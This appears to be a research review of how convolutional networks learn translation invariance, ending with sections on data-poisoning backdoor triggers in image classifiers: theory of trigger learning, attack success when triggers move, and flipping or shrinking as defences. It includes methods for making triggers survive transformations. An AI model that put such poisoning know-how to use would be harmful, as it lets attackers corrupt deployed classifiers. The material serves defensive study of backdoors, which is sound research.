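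To separate the effects of ImageNet pretraining, global average pooling, and random shifts of up to 20 pixels, Blything and colleagues trained VGG16 with and without each, in all eight combinations. The networks learned to sort 24 unfamiliar objects, each 40 pixels wide, into two categories. With global average pooling, accuracy was perfect at every displacement, regardless of the other two factors. Without it, only the pretrained networks recognised objects far from the trained position, and their accuracy fell from about 100 percent to about 85 percent at a displacement of 160 pixels. In networks with neither pooling nor pretraining, random shifts helped only in the region they covered.

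### What earlier training adds

ImageNet could help in many ways, since a network trained on it learns edges, textures and shapes as well as tolerance of movement. Biscione and Bowers suspected that the random crops in ImageNet training were responsible, because they move objects around the frame. To test this, they replaced ImageNet with their own simple image collections, this time with each item at a random position on the black square. They trained four networks on one of these collections, then trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on another collection shown at a single position. In most cases the networks recognised the new items across the square far more often than chance. For example, VGG16 learned handwritten letters at all positions and then digits at one position, and it recognised the digits across the square with 96.8 percent accuracy.

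Biscione and Bowers say that convolutional networks "can learn to be" invariant because the architecture does not guarantee invariance, but training can produce it. A network trained on objects shown at different positions can learn weights that give similar responses to an object as its position changes, even if the object is new to the network.

They checked this by comparing the activity in the second-to-last layer for an item at the left edge and the same item further right. The simplest measure would be the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of activity are proportional to each other. But a network that responds in the same way to everything would get a perfect score. They therefore correct for the similarity between different items:

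I = (T − U) / (1 − U)

The score compares T, the average similarity between two positions of the same item, with U, the average similarity between different items at those two positions. A score of 1 means that moving an item changes nothing, and 0 means that a moved item differs from the original as much as another item would. If T is 0.9 and U is 0.8, the score is only 0.5. Untrained networks almost always scored below 0.2. After training on moving items, they scored close to 1 on the collection used for training and 0.83 on average on collections they had never seen.

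A network does not need much data to learn to recognise new objects in different positions. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, trained a network on ten classes of rendered objects to decide whether two images showed the same object, then tested it on ten other classes. The network was right about new objects in different positions 95 percent of the time if the training objects had also varied in position, and 51 percent if they had not. Guessing would give 50 percent. On photographs of real objects, the figures were 93 and 51 percent. In a related test of seven ordinary classifiers, 50 training objects worked about as well as 5,000. Training on rotated or resized objects, however, did not help with shifted ones.

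### Where the learned invariance stops

Fine-tuning can destroy the invariance a network learned earlier. Networks that first learned a complex collection usually kept their invariance when they then learned a simple one at a single position, but networks trained in the opposite order often lost it. For example, networks pretrained on the ten unfamiliar shapes did poorly with every other collection. The similarity scores show that the invariance was present before fine-tuning and dropped afterwards. Biscione and Bowers attribute this to catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites weights that an earlier ability depended on. A complex new task changes more weights, so more of the earlier ability is lost.

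This happens even with familiar objects. Networks that had learned the rendered 3D objects at all positions, with at least 95 percent accuracy, were then trained on the same objects at the left edge only. Their accuracy across the square fell to about 80 percent. Biscione and Bowers think the networks had learned to ignore the areas that were empty during the second stage.

A different limit appears when some classes move and others do not. In a further set of experiments, VGG16 learned handwritten letters under various restrictions:

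- When the top right quarter of the square stayed empty, the network partly recognised letters there. It recognised E and Z perfectly, for reasons that remain unclear.
- When T to Z appeared only in the top right quarter and A to S only in the rest, the network recognised each letter only in its own area.
- When 1, 10, 20 or 25 letters appeared everywhere and the remaining ones only in the top right quarter, the network never recognised the remaining ones anywhere else.

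In the last arrangement, the network did not recognise the 26th letter outside its quarter, even though the other 25 letters moved freely. It is also not enough for the training images to cover the whole square between them. When 18 letters each stayed within one of nine areas, two to an area, the network failed to recognise them outside their areas. It later learned digits at one position and failed to recognise them at other positions.

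Position had probably become a clue to the class, which would explain why these networks failed when the transfer from moving letters to digits succeeded. If Z occurs only in the top right, ruling out Z everywhere else does not increase the training error, and it helps the network avoid mistaking other letters for Z. In the fine-tuning experiments, all ten new classes were at the same position, so position could not help to distinguish them. The order of training also differed, because the fine-tuned network had learned invariance before it was trained on the new classes.

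### How people compare

People can recognise a new object at an unfamiliar position on the retina, but researchers disagree about how well. In *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, Han, Roig and colleagues (2020) asked people who did not know the Korean script whether two briefly shown Korean letters were the same. The first letter appeared at the centre of their gaze and the second some distance away. For letters 2 degrees high (about a thumb's width at arm's length), accuracy stayed high up to 7 degrees from the centre. For letters a quarter of that size, it dropped significantly at 1 degree. Han and colleagues concluded that human translation invariance is limited.

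But vision is also less sharp away from the centre. Blything, Biscione and Bowers (2020), in *A case for robust translation tolerance in humans and CNNs*, compared letters that appeared twice at the same peripheral position with letters that appeared once on each side, at the same distance from the centre. The letters were equally blurred in both cases but shifted only in the second. Accuracy was similar, even for a shift of 14 degrees, so blur explains most of the earlier drop.

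The experiments by Blything and colleagues with 24 unfamiliar objects required people to remember more. Seventy participants learned which of two categories each object belonged to, while an eye tracker ensured that they kept looking at the centre of the screen. In one experiment, they learned the objects at the centre and were then shown them for a tenth of a second at different positions. Accuracy was 97 percent at the centre, 94 percent at 3 degrees away, 90 percent at 6 and 82 percent at 9. Blurrier peripheral vision does not explain all of this drop, because in another experiment accuracy was 93 percent at a trained peripheral position and 85 percent at an untrained one on the opposite side.

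One experiment with people resembles the test with letters in separate areas. Participants learned half the objects 9 degrees to the left and the other half 9 degrees to the right. They were 97 percent accurate when an object appeared on the side where they had learned it and 89 percent accurate when it appeared on the other, 18 degrees away. VGG16 failed at a similar task, but the comparison is not quite fair because the participants had seen objects move all their lives, whereas the network had been trained only on the letters. Of the versions of VGG16 that Blything and colleagues tested, those with ImageNet pretraining and no global average pooling came closest to human accuracy.

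Networks and humans can recognise objects with similar accuracy but by different mechanisms. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports that object representations become more tolerant of such changes from lower to higher areas of the human visual system, but less tolerant from lower to higher layers in 14 convolutional networks. Biscione and Bowers attribute a related finding by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam to a different way of training the networks.

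### Rare classes

In the letter experiments, classes differed in where they appeared. In many real datasets, classes also differ in how many examples they have, from a handful to thousands. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) asked in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* whether the invariance a network learns from large classes carries over to small ones.

They used a collection of 49 kinds of Japanese characters and removed examples until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. They then randomly rotated every image, changed the brightness of its background, or made its strokes thicker or thinner. They did not study shifts in position. They created 30 such datasets for each kind of change, with a different order of class sizes each time, so that no character was always rare.

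A classifier assigns each class a probability, and a perfectly invariant one would assign the same probabilities to an image x and its changed version x′. Zhou and colleagues measured the average difference between the two:

eKLD = E[ D( P(·|x) ‖ P(·|x′) ) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, if a change turned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5 and 0.5, D would be about 0.37. A loss of confidence therefore makes D greater than zero even if the top answer stays the same.

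For all three changes, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. Showing the rare examples more often in the later part of training helped somewhat, but the pattern remained. It could have arisen because small classes contain fewer different characters to learn from. In a control experiment, every class had five original images, and the larger classes differed only in having more changed copies of them. The trend was the same, so invariance depended mainly on how much variation the network had seen within each class.

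To remedy this, they learn the variation from the whole dataset and apply it to the rare classes. They train a generative model, without class labels, to turn one image into plausible variants, then add these variants to the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged so that every class counts equally. The first column of figures is for training that shows rare examples more often, and the other two are for the same training with variants added.

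| Dataset | No added variants | Generated variants | True transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, varied background | 42.2 | 50.0 | 44.2 |
| Characters, varied stroke width | 39.5 | 49.2 | 53.6 |
| German traffic signs | 64.5 | 75.2 | not available |
| CIFAR-10, made unbalanced | 74.3 | 77.3 | not available |

The method made no difference on iNaturalist, a much larger collection with over 8,000 species. Zhou and colleagues did not try it on rotation, the change most similar to a shift, because they knew of no generative model of this type that had learned to rotate images. For translation, anyone who knows that position shouldn't matter can use a simpler remedy and shift the training images directly.

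### Missing positions and newer models

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested networks on classes they had seen often but not at every angle. They rotated handwritten digits to eight angles and left the upright version of one digit out of the training data. A dense network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer all did much worse on the missing version than on other test images, even after more than 1,000 passes through the training data. Accuracy improved when the digits were rotated to more angles, which narrowed the gap on either side of the missing one. They conclude that the networks had not learned in general that rotation leaves a digit's identity unchanged, and succeeded only when the training data included similar enough examples.

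In their theory of very wide networks, the effect of translation depends on the last layer. With a dense last layer, the network does not in general treat shifted copies of an image as equivalent, so a position missing from the training data is a problem, just as a missing angle is. With global average pooling, the network treats all shifted copies as equivalent, so training on one position is enough. The proof assumes circular padding and no subsampling, so it does not rule out failures like that of ResNet-50.

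No one appears to have repeated the one-position test on an image model from 2025 or 2026. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues still describe networks trained with random crops and shifts as having learned to "memorize invariance", but recent work on transformers suggests that training can produce something more general than memorised positions. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) trained transformers on 3D objects represented as lists of points, with 16 shifted copies of each object. A transformer's attention step computes weighted averages of its inputs. If a shift leaves the weights unchanged, it moves every point and every average by the same amount, so the difference between a point and an average stays the same. The trained networks' attention weights hardly changed under shifts. This explains how a network could learn invariance from augmentation, but the experiment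 used points with explicit coordinates, not photographs, and did not test objects seen at only one position during training.

### A trigger as a rare class that never moves

None of these experiments involved a backdoor, so applying them to triggers is an inference. A trigger that an attacker always stamps in the bottom right corner resembles a rare class whose examples all appear in one place, even if other objects in the training data appear all over the frame. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that invariance learned from common classes would extend poorly to the trigger, and the letter experiments suggest the same for invariance to position in particular. A network trained from scratch on such data would therefore probably learn to detect the trigger only in that corner, if its architecture allows it.

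The comparison is weaker in one respect, because position ruled out certain classes in the letter experiments, whereas a trigger's position alone predicts nothing. Tying the trigger to the corner helps the network only if similar patterns elsewhere in ordinary images would cause false alarms. Ordinary images are more likely to contain something resembling a plain grey square than an intricate coloured pattern, so the network may tie the grey square more closely to its training position.

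Pretraining could also affect where a trigger works. A trigger looks the same every time, so it is simple to learn, and learning simple new items reduced the invariance of pretrained networks least. A trigger added during fine-tuning may therefore work far from its training position even if the attacker never moved it. If training applies random shifts after the attacker has stamped the images, the shifts move the trigger too, but the VGG16 experiments suggest that this would help it work mainly within the range of those shifts. Global average pooling should make the trigger work across a much wider area, but in a network like ResNet-50 the trigger might still succeed at one position and fail a few pixels away.

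## What does theory say about learning patterns that move and patterns that do not?

If an attacker always stamps a trigger in the bottom right corner, the network gets no example of it anywhere else. Many detectors fit such data equally well, so something other than the data must determine where the trigger works after training. Several theorems show how much weight sharing helps a network learn patterns that move, but the theorems about patterns that never move mostly concern recognising a pattern where the network learned it.

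### Why one training position leaves the question open

Divide an image x into k patches, x₁ to xₖ, and let g be a function that gives 1 if a patch contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that every stamped training image has the trigger in patch p. Compare two detectors:

g(x_p)  (fixed-position detector)

maxᵢ g(xᵢ)  (any-position detector)

Both detectors give 1 on every stamped training image and 0 on every clean image that does not contain the pattern. Their training errors are identical, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. Many other detectors fit too, since the network could respond to the trigger in any set of patches that includes p. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so there are about 281 trillion (2⁴⁸) such sets.

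The data favour the fixed-position detector if clean images contain the pattern outside patch p, since only the any-position detector then raises false alarms. Otherwise the two remain tied. The data cannot favour the any-position detector, because every stamped image has the trigger at p.

Even rare mistakes by g can matter when a detector checks every position. If g responds wrongly to one clean patch in a thousand, independently for each patch, the fixed-position detector raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of clean images, and the any-position detector on 1 − 0.999⁴⁹, or 4.8 percent.

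### How architecture and training settle it

Suppose that a network adds up the responses of g with a separate final weight aᵢ for each patch, so that its output is Σᵢ aᵢ g(xᵢ). Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in small steps that reduce the error. For one training image, the step is

aᵢ ← aᵢ − η · e · g(xᵢ)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and e is the rate at which the error changes with the output. If the pattern never appears in patch i, then g(xᵢ) is always 0 and aᵢ keeps its starting value. A network whose final weights start at zero therefore becomes a fixed-position detector. If earlier training left suitable weights at the other positions, the trigger can work in places where the network never encountered it. This would fit the finding of Biscione and Bowers that pretrained networks often recognise new objects away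 from the trained position.

Weight decay, a common training rule, shrinks all weights slightly at every step, including such leftovers. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, an unused weight falls to 37 percent of its starting value after 100,000 steps. A short round of fine-tuning at a lower learning rate would leave it almost unchanged. In a real network, the same weights are also used to detect other patterns, so training changes them for other reasons too.

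A real network also has to learn g. A locally connected network has small filters, like a convolutional network, but it has separate weights at each position, so it learns g only where the trigger appears. The table below compares three architectures after training with the trigger in patch p.

| Architecture | Filter at other positions | Final weight at other positions | Likely detector |
|---|---|---|---|
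| Locally connected | Has not learned the trigger | Has not learned the trigger | Fixed-position |
| Convolutional, separate final weights | Same as at p | Depends on the starting value | Either |
| Convolutional, global pooling | Same as at p | Same as at p | Any-position |

The last row assumes that zero padding and subsampling do not disturb the feature map.

### How many examples a moving pattern takes

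If a pattern appears at every position during training, even a locally connected network can learn to recognise it everywhere. Weight sharing should reduce the number of examples this takes, but the reduction is hard to prove. In *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds*, Pitas, Loukas and colleagues (2019) derived upper limits on how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. The limits for convolutional and locally connected networks were the same, apart from logarithmic factors. Yet when they replaced half of a CIFAR-10 sample with shifted copies of the other half, a convolutional network had a smaller gap between training and test error at the same value of their complexity measure, an advantage that the measure did not capture. To prove that one architecture needs fewer examples than another, one must also show that the other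 fails below a certain number of examples.

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, proved limits of both kinds. In their data model, an image consists of k patches with d numbers each. A fixed pattern w*, a vector of length 1, appears in one patch chosen at random, with either a plus or a minus sign. Random noise of variance σ² covers the whole image:

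xᵢ = y · w* + noise in the chosen patch, and xⱼ = noise in every other patch

The label y is the sign of the pattern, +1 or −1, and does not depend on the patch. Three networks with one hidden layer have to learn it:

Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)  (dense)

Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · xᵢ)  (locally connected)

Σᵢ φ(w · xᵢ)  (convolutional)

Each unit of the dense network has weights for the whole image, while each unit of the locally connected network has weights only for its own patch. The units of the convolutional network all share one filter. The function φ sets values between −b and b to zero, which suppresses weak responses to noise.

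The lower limits need a restriction on the training method. A dense network can represent anything a convolutional network can, so a method designed for the purpose could set the dense network's weights to imitate a convolutional one. Lahoti and colleagues rule this out by requiring the method to perform equally well when the input coordinates are rotated in ways that suit the architecture. Gradient descent from random Gaussian weights meets this requirement.

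The table gives the limits, without constant and logarithmic factors, and their values for 49 colour patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

| Network | Necessary examples | Sufficient examples | Values for k = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | σ²k²d | not given | 7,375,872 σ² necessary |
| Locally connected | σ²kd | σ²k(k + d) | 150,528 σ² necessary, 152,929 σ² sufficient |
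| Convolutional | not given | σ²(k + d) | 3,121 σ² sufficient |

Each step down the table reduces the number of training images needed by a factor of about 48. In a locally connected network, each filter learns only from the images that have the pattern in its own patch, about one in 49. Learning d numbers through the noise takes on the order of σ²d such images, and the network has to do this k times. A dense network also has to learn which of its kd inputs belong together, which multiplies the number of images needed by another factor of k. The convolutional network learns one filter from all the images. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra k in k + d to their analysis of gradient descent, though an efficient method may actually need those extra images.

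The factor of 48 describes how the required numbers of examples grow. The proofs give explicit constants for two of the limits. At k = 49, the locally connected network needs at least about 25,000σ² examples, and about 74,000σ² are enough for the convolutional one. Because the second number is larger, these limits do not establish a gap at this size, and the theorem guarantees one only for larger k and d. Except for the lower limit on locally connected networks, the results also assume weak noise, with σ no more than about 1/√k, or 1/7 here.

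As a step in the proofs, Lahoti and colleagues also consider a pattern that always appears in the same patch. This reduces the lower limits by a factor of k, to σ²kd for the dense network and σ²d for the locally connected one. A locally connected network may therefore lose little by not sharing weights if the pattern never moves. These limits apply only to recognition in the trained patch. If someone moved the pattern after training, the locally connected network would probably miss it, because the filter at the new position had received only noise. The convolutional network would recognise it, because its formula adds up all patches in the same way. Real networks with dense final layers do not treat all patches equally. The theorem also does not cover pretrained weights or networks with more than one hidden layer. Its patches do not overlap, so padding plays no role.

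### Exactly P times as many steps

*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) compares a convolutional network with a locally connected one throughout training. Both networks are students that learn to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which is a fixed convolutional network. The input has P positions, which correspond to the k patches above, with D random numbers at each. Both students receive a new example at every step.

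Mori and Weber prove that if the positions are uncorrelated and D is very large, the two students follow the same path, but the locally connected student takes exactly P times as many steps to reach a given error. With 49 positions, an error that the convolutional student reaches in 1,000 steps takes the locally connected student 49,000. In simulations with P = 4 and D = 1,000, the two error curves coincided when the locally connected student's time was divided by 4.

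The reason is visible in a single training step. For filters that cover one position, and without constant factors, the changes are:

change in the shared filter = η · e · (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_P x_P)

change in the separate filter at position p = η · e · s_p x_p

Here e is the error on the current example and s_p is the slope of the nonlinear function at position p. The shared filter receives P contributions and each separate filter receives one, so on average the shared filter moves P times as far in the right direction. Each step also has a random part, because it is based on only one example. If the positions are uncorrelated, the variances of the contributions add up, so the variance of the random part is also P times as large for the shared filter. Because the average movement and the variance grow by the same factor, the match is exact even when the steps are not small.

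In natural images, different positions are correlated. If the contribution from each of P positions has variance 1 and every pair has correlation c, their sum has variance P + P(P − 1)c. For P = 49, the variance is 49 without correlation and 1,225 with a correlation of 0.5. Correlation makes the shared filter much noisier because random variation in one example affects it through many positions. In a simulation with P = 4, a correlation of 0.5 and equal learning rates, the locally connected student learned faster even without any correction for time.

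If the labels contain random errors, some error also remains after long training. For small learning rates it is approximately

(ην/π) · [P/√(1 + 2T) + P(P − 1)c/√((1 + T)² − T²c²)]  (convolutional)

(ην/π) · P/√(1 + 2T)  (locally connected)

where ν is the variance of the label errors and T measures the size of the teacher's weights. For P = 49, c = 0.5 and T = 1, the remaining error of the convolutional student is about 22 times that of the locally connected one.

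This comparison gives both students the same learning rate, which disadvantages the convolutional one. Mori and Weber also chose the best constant rate for each student and each length of training. With these rates, the locally connected student did better when training was short and correlation was strong, and the convolutional student did better when training was long. The convolutional student's best rate was lower, which reduced its noise. Correlation therefore weakens and can delay the advantage of weight sharing, but does not eliminate it.

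Another of their results resembles the problem of the single training position, because the data do not determine where the pattern sits in the filter. When the student's filter is wider than the teacher's, the pattern can sit at several places inside it, and all of them give the same output. A filter three positions wide, for example, can hold a one-position pattern in three ways. In numerical solutions of their equations, training stalled until tiny differences among the random starting weights had grown large enough to favour one of these places. This raised the number of examples needed from the order of D to the order of D log D.

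The teacher treats all positions alike, so the theory does not cover a trigger that stays in one corner. The input contains no localised object, and the correlation between positions is the same at any distance, whereas in photographs it declines with distance. The positions form a ring, so there is no border and padding has no effect. As in the model of Lahoti and colleagues, the network has one hidden layer and training starts from random weights.

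Data augmentation may similarly reduce the number of examples needed. According to Mori and Weber, Waber and colleagues found in 2026 that weight sharing and data augmentation reduce this number by a factor equal to the number of patches, for independent random inputs and a filter that spans all of them. Augmentation could help a network learn a trigger in this way only if it also moved the trigger.

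A network can learn from few examples without learning to ignore position. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, studied networks that share weights and pool the results, by averaging or otherwise. For a given size of the inputs and weights, their upper bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks as the square root of the number of examples grows, and does not depend on the number of positions. They obtained similar bounds for some forms of weight sharing that are not equivariant, so sharing can reduce the number of examples needed even when the feature map does not shift with the input.

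### Patterns that stay in one place

In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) study a task where the input is a row of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label depends only on m neighbouring bits at one fixed position. Their convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere but has separate final weights for each position. They prove that gradient descent can train it in a reasonable time if m is at most about log n.

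A dense network fails on some of these tasks. In one, the label is the product of the m bits, so changing any one of them reverses it. For n = 1,024, m = 10 and 1,000 hidden units, their formula limits the average squared gradient of the first layer to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ at the start of training, which gives gradient descent practically no information about which way to change the weights. Small filters remove this difficulty because each one takes only a few neighbouring bits as input.

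The proof of this result does not use weight sharing, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz point out that a locally connected network, which has a separate filter at each position, does just as well. This is compatible with the theorem of Lahoti and colleagues, because each separate filter receives only a fraction of the examples when a pattern moves, but the filter at a fixed pattern's position receives all of them. Mori and Weber cite a related finding by Favero and colleagues from 2021 for kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between examples. Small filters changed the exponent with which the error falls as data accumulate, but translation invariance did not. Invariance can still reduce the number of examples needed by a constant factor such as P.

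The proof builds a fixed-position detector from shared filters, much like the one in the six-cell example. It starts with random filters that each respond to exactly one combination of m bits. With enough filters, every combination has at least one that responds to it. Setting the final weights to zero everywhere except at the relevant position gives a network that follows the rule perfectly. For m = 10, the proof requires more than 94,000 filters for the construction to succeed with 99 percent probability.

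If the bits in this task vary freely, the relevant combination also appears elsewhere in the row, where it has no effect on the label, so a detector that responded to it at any position would make many errors in training. Most backdoor triggers, by contrast, seldom appear in clean images, so training pushes a network less strongly towards detecting them only at a fixed position. The theorem also measures success only on rows like those in training. It does not cover pretrained weights, deeper networks or patterns that appear in a new place after training, and its filters are applied only to complete groups of bits, without padding.

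### Theory of backdoor training

Manoj and Blum showed in 2021 that a successful backdoor attack exists whenever a class of models has some capacity to memorise, according to the summary in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024). Li and Liu instead followed the training of a convolutional network on stamped images step by step.

In their model, an image has P patches. One contains a feature that indicates the class, one contains strong noise, and the others contain weak background noise. There are K possible features, all equally common. The attacker stamps and relabels some images from outside the target class, always putting the trigger into the same background patch, such as a corner. The network is

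F(x) = Σ_c Σ_p φ(w_c · x_p)

where c runs over the filters and φ is a nonlinear function that grows very slowly near zero, so a weak response produces a small gradient and learning accelerates as the response grows.

Training then resembles a race between the trigger and the ordinary features. Let n be the number of images, n_b the number of stamped ones, u the length of a feature vector and v the length of the trigger vector. Ignoring noise and constant factors, the learning times are proportional to:

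nK / ((n − n_b) · u³)  (ordinary feature)

n / (n_b · v³)  (trigger)

If 1 percent of the images are stamped and there are ten features, a trigger as strong as a feature takes about ten times as long to learn as the feature. A trigger three times as strong takes about a third as long as a feature, because learning speed grows with the cube of the trigger's strength. The formal theorem requires an even stronger trigger. For features of length 1, v² must be much larger than n/(n_b K), which is 10 in this example. Under this and several other conditions, the trained network classifies clean images correctly with high probability and assigns the target label to stamped images from other classes.

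The model assumes that position doesn't matter, because its network adds up all patches with equal weight. Swapping the contents of two patches leaves the output unchanged, so a trigger trained in the corner would work equally well in any other background patch, apart from slight differences in the noise it covers. If each patch had its own final weights, as in the network of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, the trigger would not train the weights at other positions, and its effect there would depend on their starting values.

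A further assumption is that the trigger vector is at right angles to every ordinary feature, so a filter tuned to the trigger does not respond to any of them. Clean images then hardly ever cause false alarms, whereas photographs that happen to contain a grey square can. With so few false alarms, training no longer favours detecting the trigger only at a fixed position.

Li and Liu's experiments support the part of the theory about the number of stamped images. With 6,000 handwritten digits, the attack succeeded on 0.3 percent of images from outside the target class when 1 percent of the training images were stamped, 84 percent when 2 percent were, and 98 percent when 4 percent were. These comparisons varied the size of the training set and the share of stamped images, but not the trigger's position at test time. The theorem does not cover padding or pretraining, and its network has only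 one layer of trainable filters. Although the trigger never moves during training, the theorem cannot predict whether a real network would recognise it elsewhere. Other researchers have studied moved triggers directly, with a lemma about kernel models and experiments.

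## Does a backdoor trained at one position work at another in a convolutional network?

If a trigger stays in one position throughout training, a network can fit the training data equally well by detecting it only there or anywhere in the image, so only experiments can show which it learns. In the most direct tests, on small photographs, convolutional networks responded reliably to the trigger only at its training position. Shifting it by one to three pixels made the attack fail more often than not.

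### Moving the trigger by a few pixels

Li and colleagues trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. They stamped a black and grey square, 3 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images and gave these images the target label. When the square was in the same corner of the test images, the attack success rate was 100 percent. They then moved the square across the test images and mapped the success rate at each position. Moving it only two or three pixels cut the success rate to below 50 percent. A shorter paper by the same team, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), reports the same test.

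Most other changes weakened the attack much less. With a black and white square as the trigger and ResNet-34 as the network, Li and colleagues added random noise until accuracy on clean images fell from 94 to 36 percent, and the attack still succeeded every time. Changing the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation also made no difference. Darkening the grey pixels of the original square reduced success, but brightening them did not. A badly degraded trigger in the right place therefore worked better than an intact one a few pixels away.

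ResNet-18 was even more sensitive in an earlier test by Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set*. They put a small picture of a butterfly in the bottom left corner of 150 CIFAR-10 photographs of deer and labelled them as horses. For each position of the butterfly, the table gives the share of 1,000 stamped test photographs of deer that the trained network classified as horses.

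| Position of the butterfly in the test | Success (percent) |
|---|---|
| Same corner as in training | 99.7 |
| One pixel further up | 47.8 |
| One pixel further right | 14.4 |
| Random | 4.1 |

When the butterfly's position varied in training, the backdoor worked at random test positions 98.0 percent of the time, with the same network, pattern and number of stamped images. ResNet-18 can therefore learn to detect this pattern almost anywhere, but it did not do so when the pattern stayed in one position during training.

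These failures must come from zero padding or subsampling in earlier layers, because the final dense layers don't receive a spatial map. ResNets apply global average pooling before the final layer, and VGG-19's five pooling layers reduce a 32×32-pixel image to a single cell. Padding has an especially strong effect on the small maps near the end of the network, where most cells lie at the border, so networks may be more sensitive to position on tiny images than on large ones.

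The sudden drop after one pixel also suggests subsampling. Versions of ResNet-18 for small images commonly subsample by a factor of 8 in each direction, so the alignment used in training recurs at one position in 64. If alignment alone mattered, the three alignments that Xiang and colleagues measured would contribute (99.7 + 47.8 + 14.4) / 64, or 2.5 percent, to the average over random positions. The measured average of 4.1 percent is close enough that subsampling could be the main cause in this network. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, found no such recurrence in a small network with dense layers, which responded at only one of 900 positions, the one used in training.

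### Flipping and shrinking the image

Someone who receives a stamped image may not know where the trigger is, but can move everything in the image. Li and colleagues tried two ways of doing this to test images before classifying them. One flips the image from left to right. The other shrinks it by a few pixels, then randomly pads it with zeros back to its original size, which shifts the content.

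The table gives the attack success rate in percent, first for VGG-19 and then for ResNet-34. In the first two rows the trigger stayed in one place during training, and in the last two it went through random versions of the same transformations.

| Trigger and training | Unchanged | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner square, fixed | 100 / 100 | 1.1 / 0.8 | 22.7 / 14.9 | 1.6 / 1.5 |
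| Symmetrical trigger, fixed | 95.6 / 98.7 | 95.7 / 98.8 | 67.1 / 24.2 | 3.7 / 4.8 |
| Corner square, random | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Symmetrical trigger, random | 86.0 / 96.4 | 86.3 / 97.3 | 97.2 / 97.4 | 90.9 / 98.7 |

Flipping the image moves the corner square to the opposite corner and almost eliminates the attack. A symmetrical trigger keeps working because it looks the same and occupies the same pixels after a flip, so flipping the underlying photograph does not by itself stop an attack. But flipping also mirrors the pattern inside the corner square, which makes it unclear how much of that trigger's failure comes from its new position. Testing a corner square with a symmetrical pattern would separate the two effects.

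Shrinking the image by 4 pixels leaves five possible placements in each direction, or 25 in all, and only one keeps the square in the corner. If all placements are equally likely, an attack that worked only in the corner would succeed 4 percent of the time. The measured rates for the corner square are lower, perhaps because shrinking also blurs the square and reduces it to about 2.6 pixels wide. Shrinking by 2 pixels leaves nine placements, so such an attack would succeed 11 percent of the time. The measured rates are higher than that, which suggests that the attack sometimes still worked a pixel or two from the corner.

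A defender can use either transformation without retraining the network or knowing the trigger. On the networks whose trigger was the corner square, flipping lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. Shrinking by 4 pixels lowered it by 4.3 points for VGG-19 and 2.7 for ResNet-34.

### Training with a trigger that moves

For the last two rows of the table, Li and colleagues flipped all the training images at random and shrank them by up to 4 pixels after stamping. They included the clean images because the black edges left by shrinking could otherwise have become a trigger. The corner square then succeeded in every test. The symmetrical trigger was less reliable, which they attribute partly to having stamped fewer images (a quarter of the target class, or 2.5 percent of the whole training set).

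The improvement did not extend far beyond the range of the training transformations. Attack success fell steeply when the test images shrank by more than 4 pixels. Similarly, in the earlier experiments, random shifts helped VGG16 recognise objects only in the region the shifts had covered. But stronger shrinking also makes the trigger smaller, so position may not be the only reason for the drop.

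The method also works with far fewer stamped images. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with ResNet-18 and stamped only 5 percent of the training set. The success rate was 94.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 90.3 percent on German traffic signs, compared with 97.2 and 94.8 percent for an ordinary fixed trigger. On the traffic signs, accuracy on clean images was also about 5 points lower than with the fixed trigger.

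Xu and colleagues also showed that a ResNet can learn position itself as a trigger. They shifted some training images 6 pixels to the right and gave them the target label, then shifted the rest by at most 3 pixels and kept their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, 99.7 percent of test images shifted by 6 pixels received the target label. On the traffic signs, the attack succeeded less often at shifts other than 6 pixels, although similar shifts sometimes worked. The network had to distinguish the shifts because this training set, unlike one with an ordinary fixed trigger, included correctly labeled examples at other positions. It may have used the width of the strip that a shift leaves along the edge of the image, rather than the object's position.

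### What the networks respond to

Li and colleagues also computed saliency maps for stamped images before and after shrinking them. These maps show how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the score of the predicted class. In networks trained with a fixed trigger, the most influential pixels were mainly in the trigger before shrinking but followed the outline of the object afterwards. In networks trained with random transformations, they were mainly in the trigger both times.

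Li and colleagues also compared the channels inside each network. For every image, they fitted a gate to each channel, a number that multiplies the channel's output. They made the gates as small as possible while keeping the network's final output nearly the same, so the gates that remained large mark the channels on which the decision depends. They used 100 photographs, each in a clean version, a stamped version, and a transformed copy of the stamped version. The gates for the transformed images resembled those for the clean images after training with a fixed trigger, but resembled those for the stamped images after training with random transformations.

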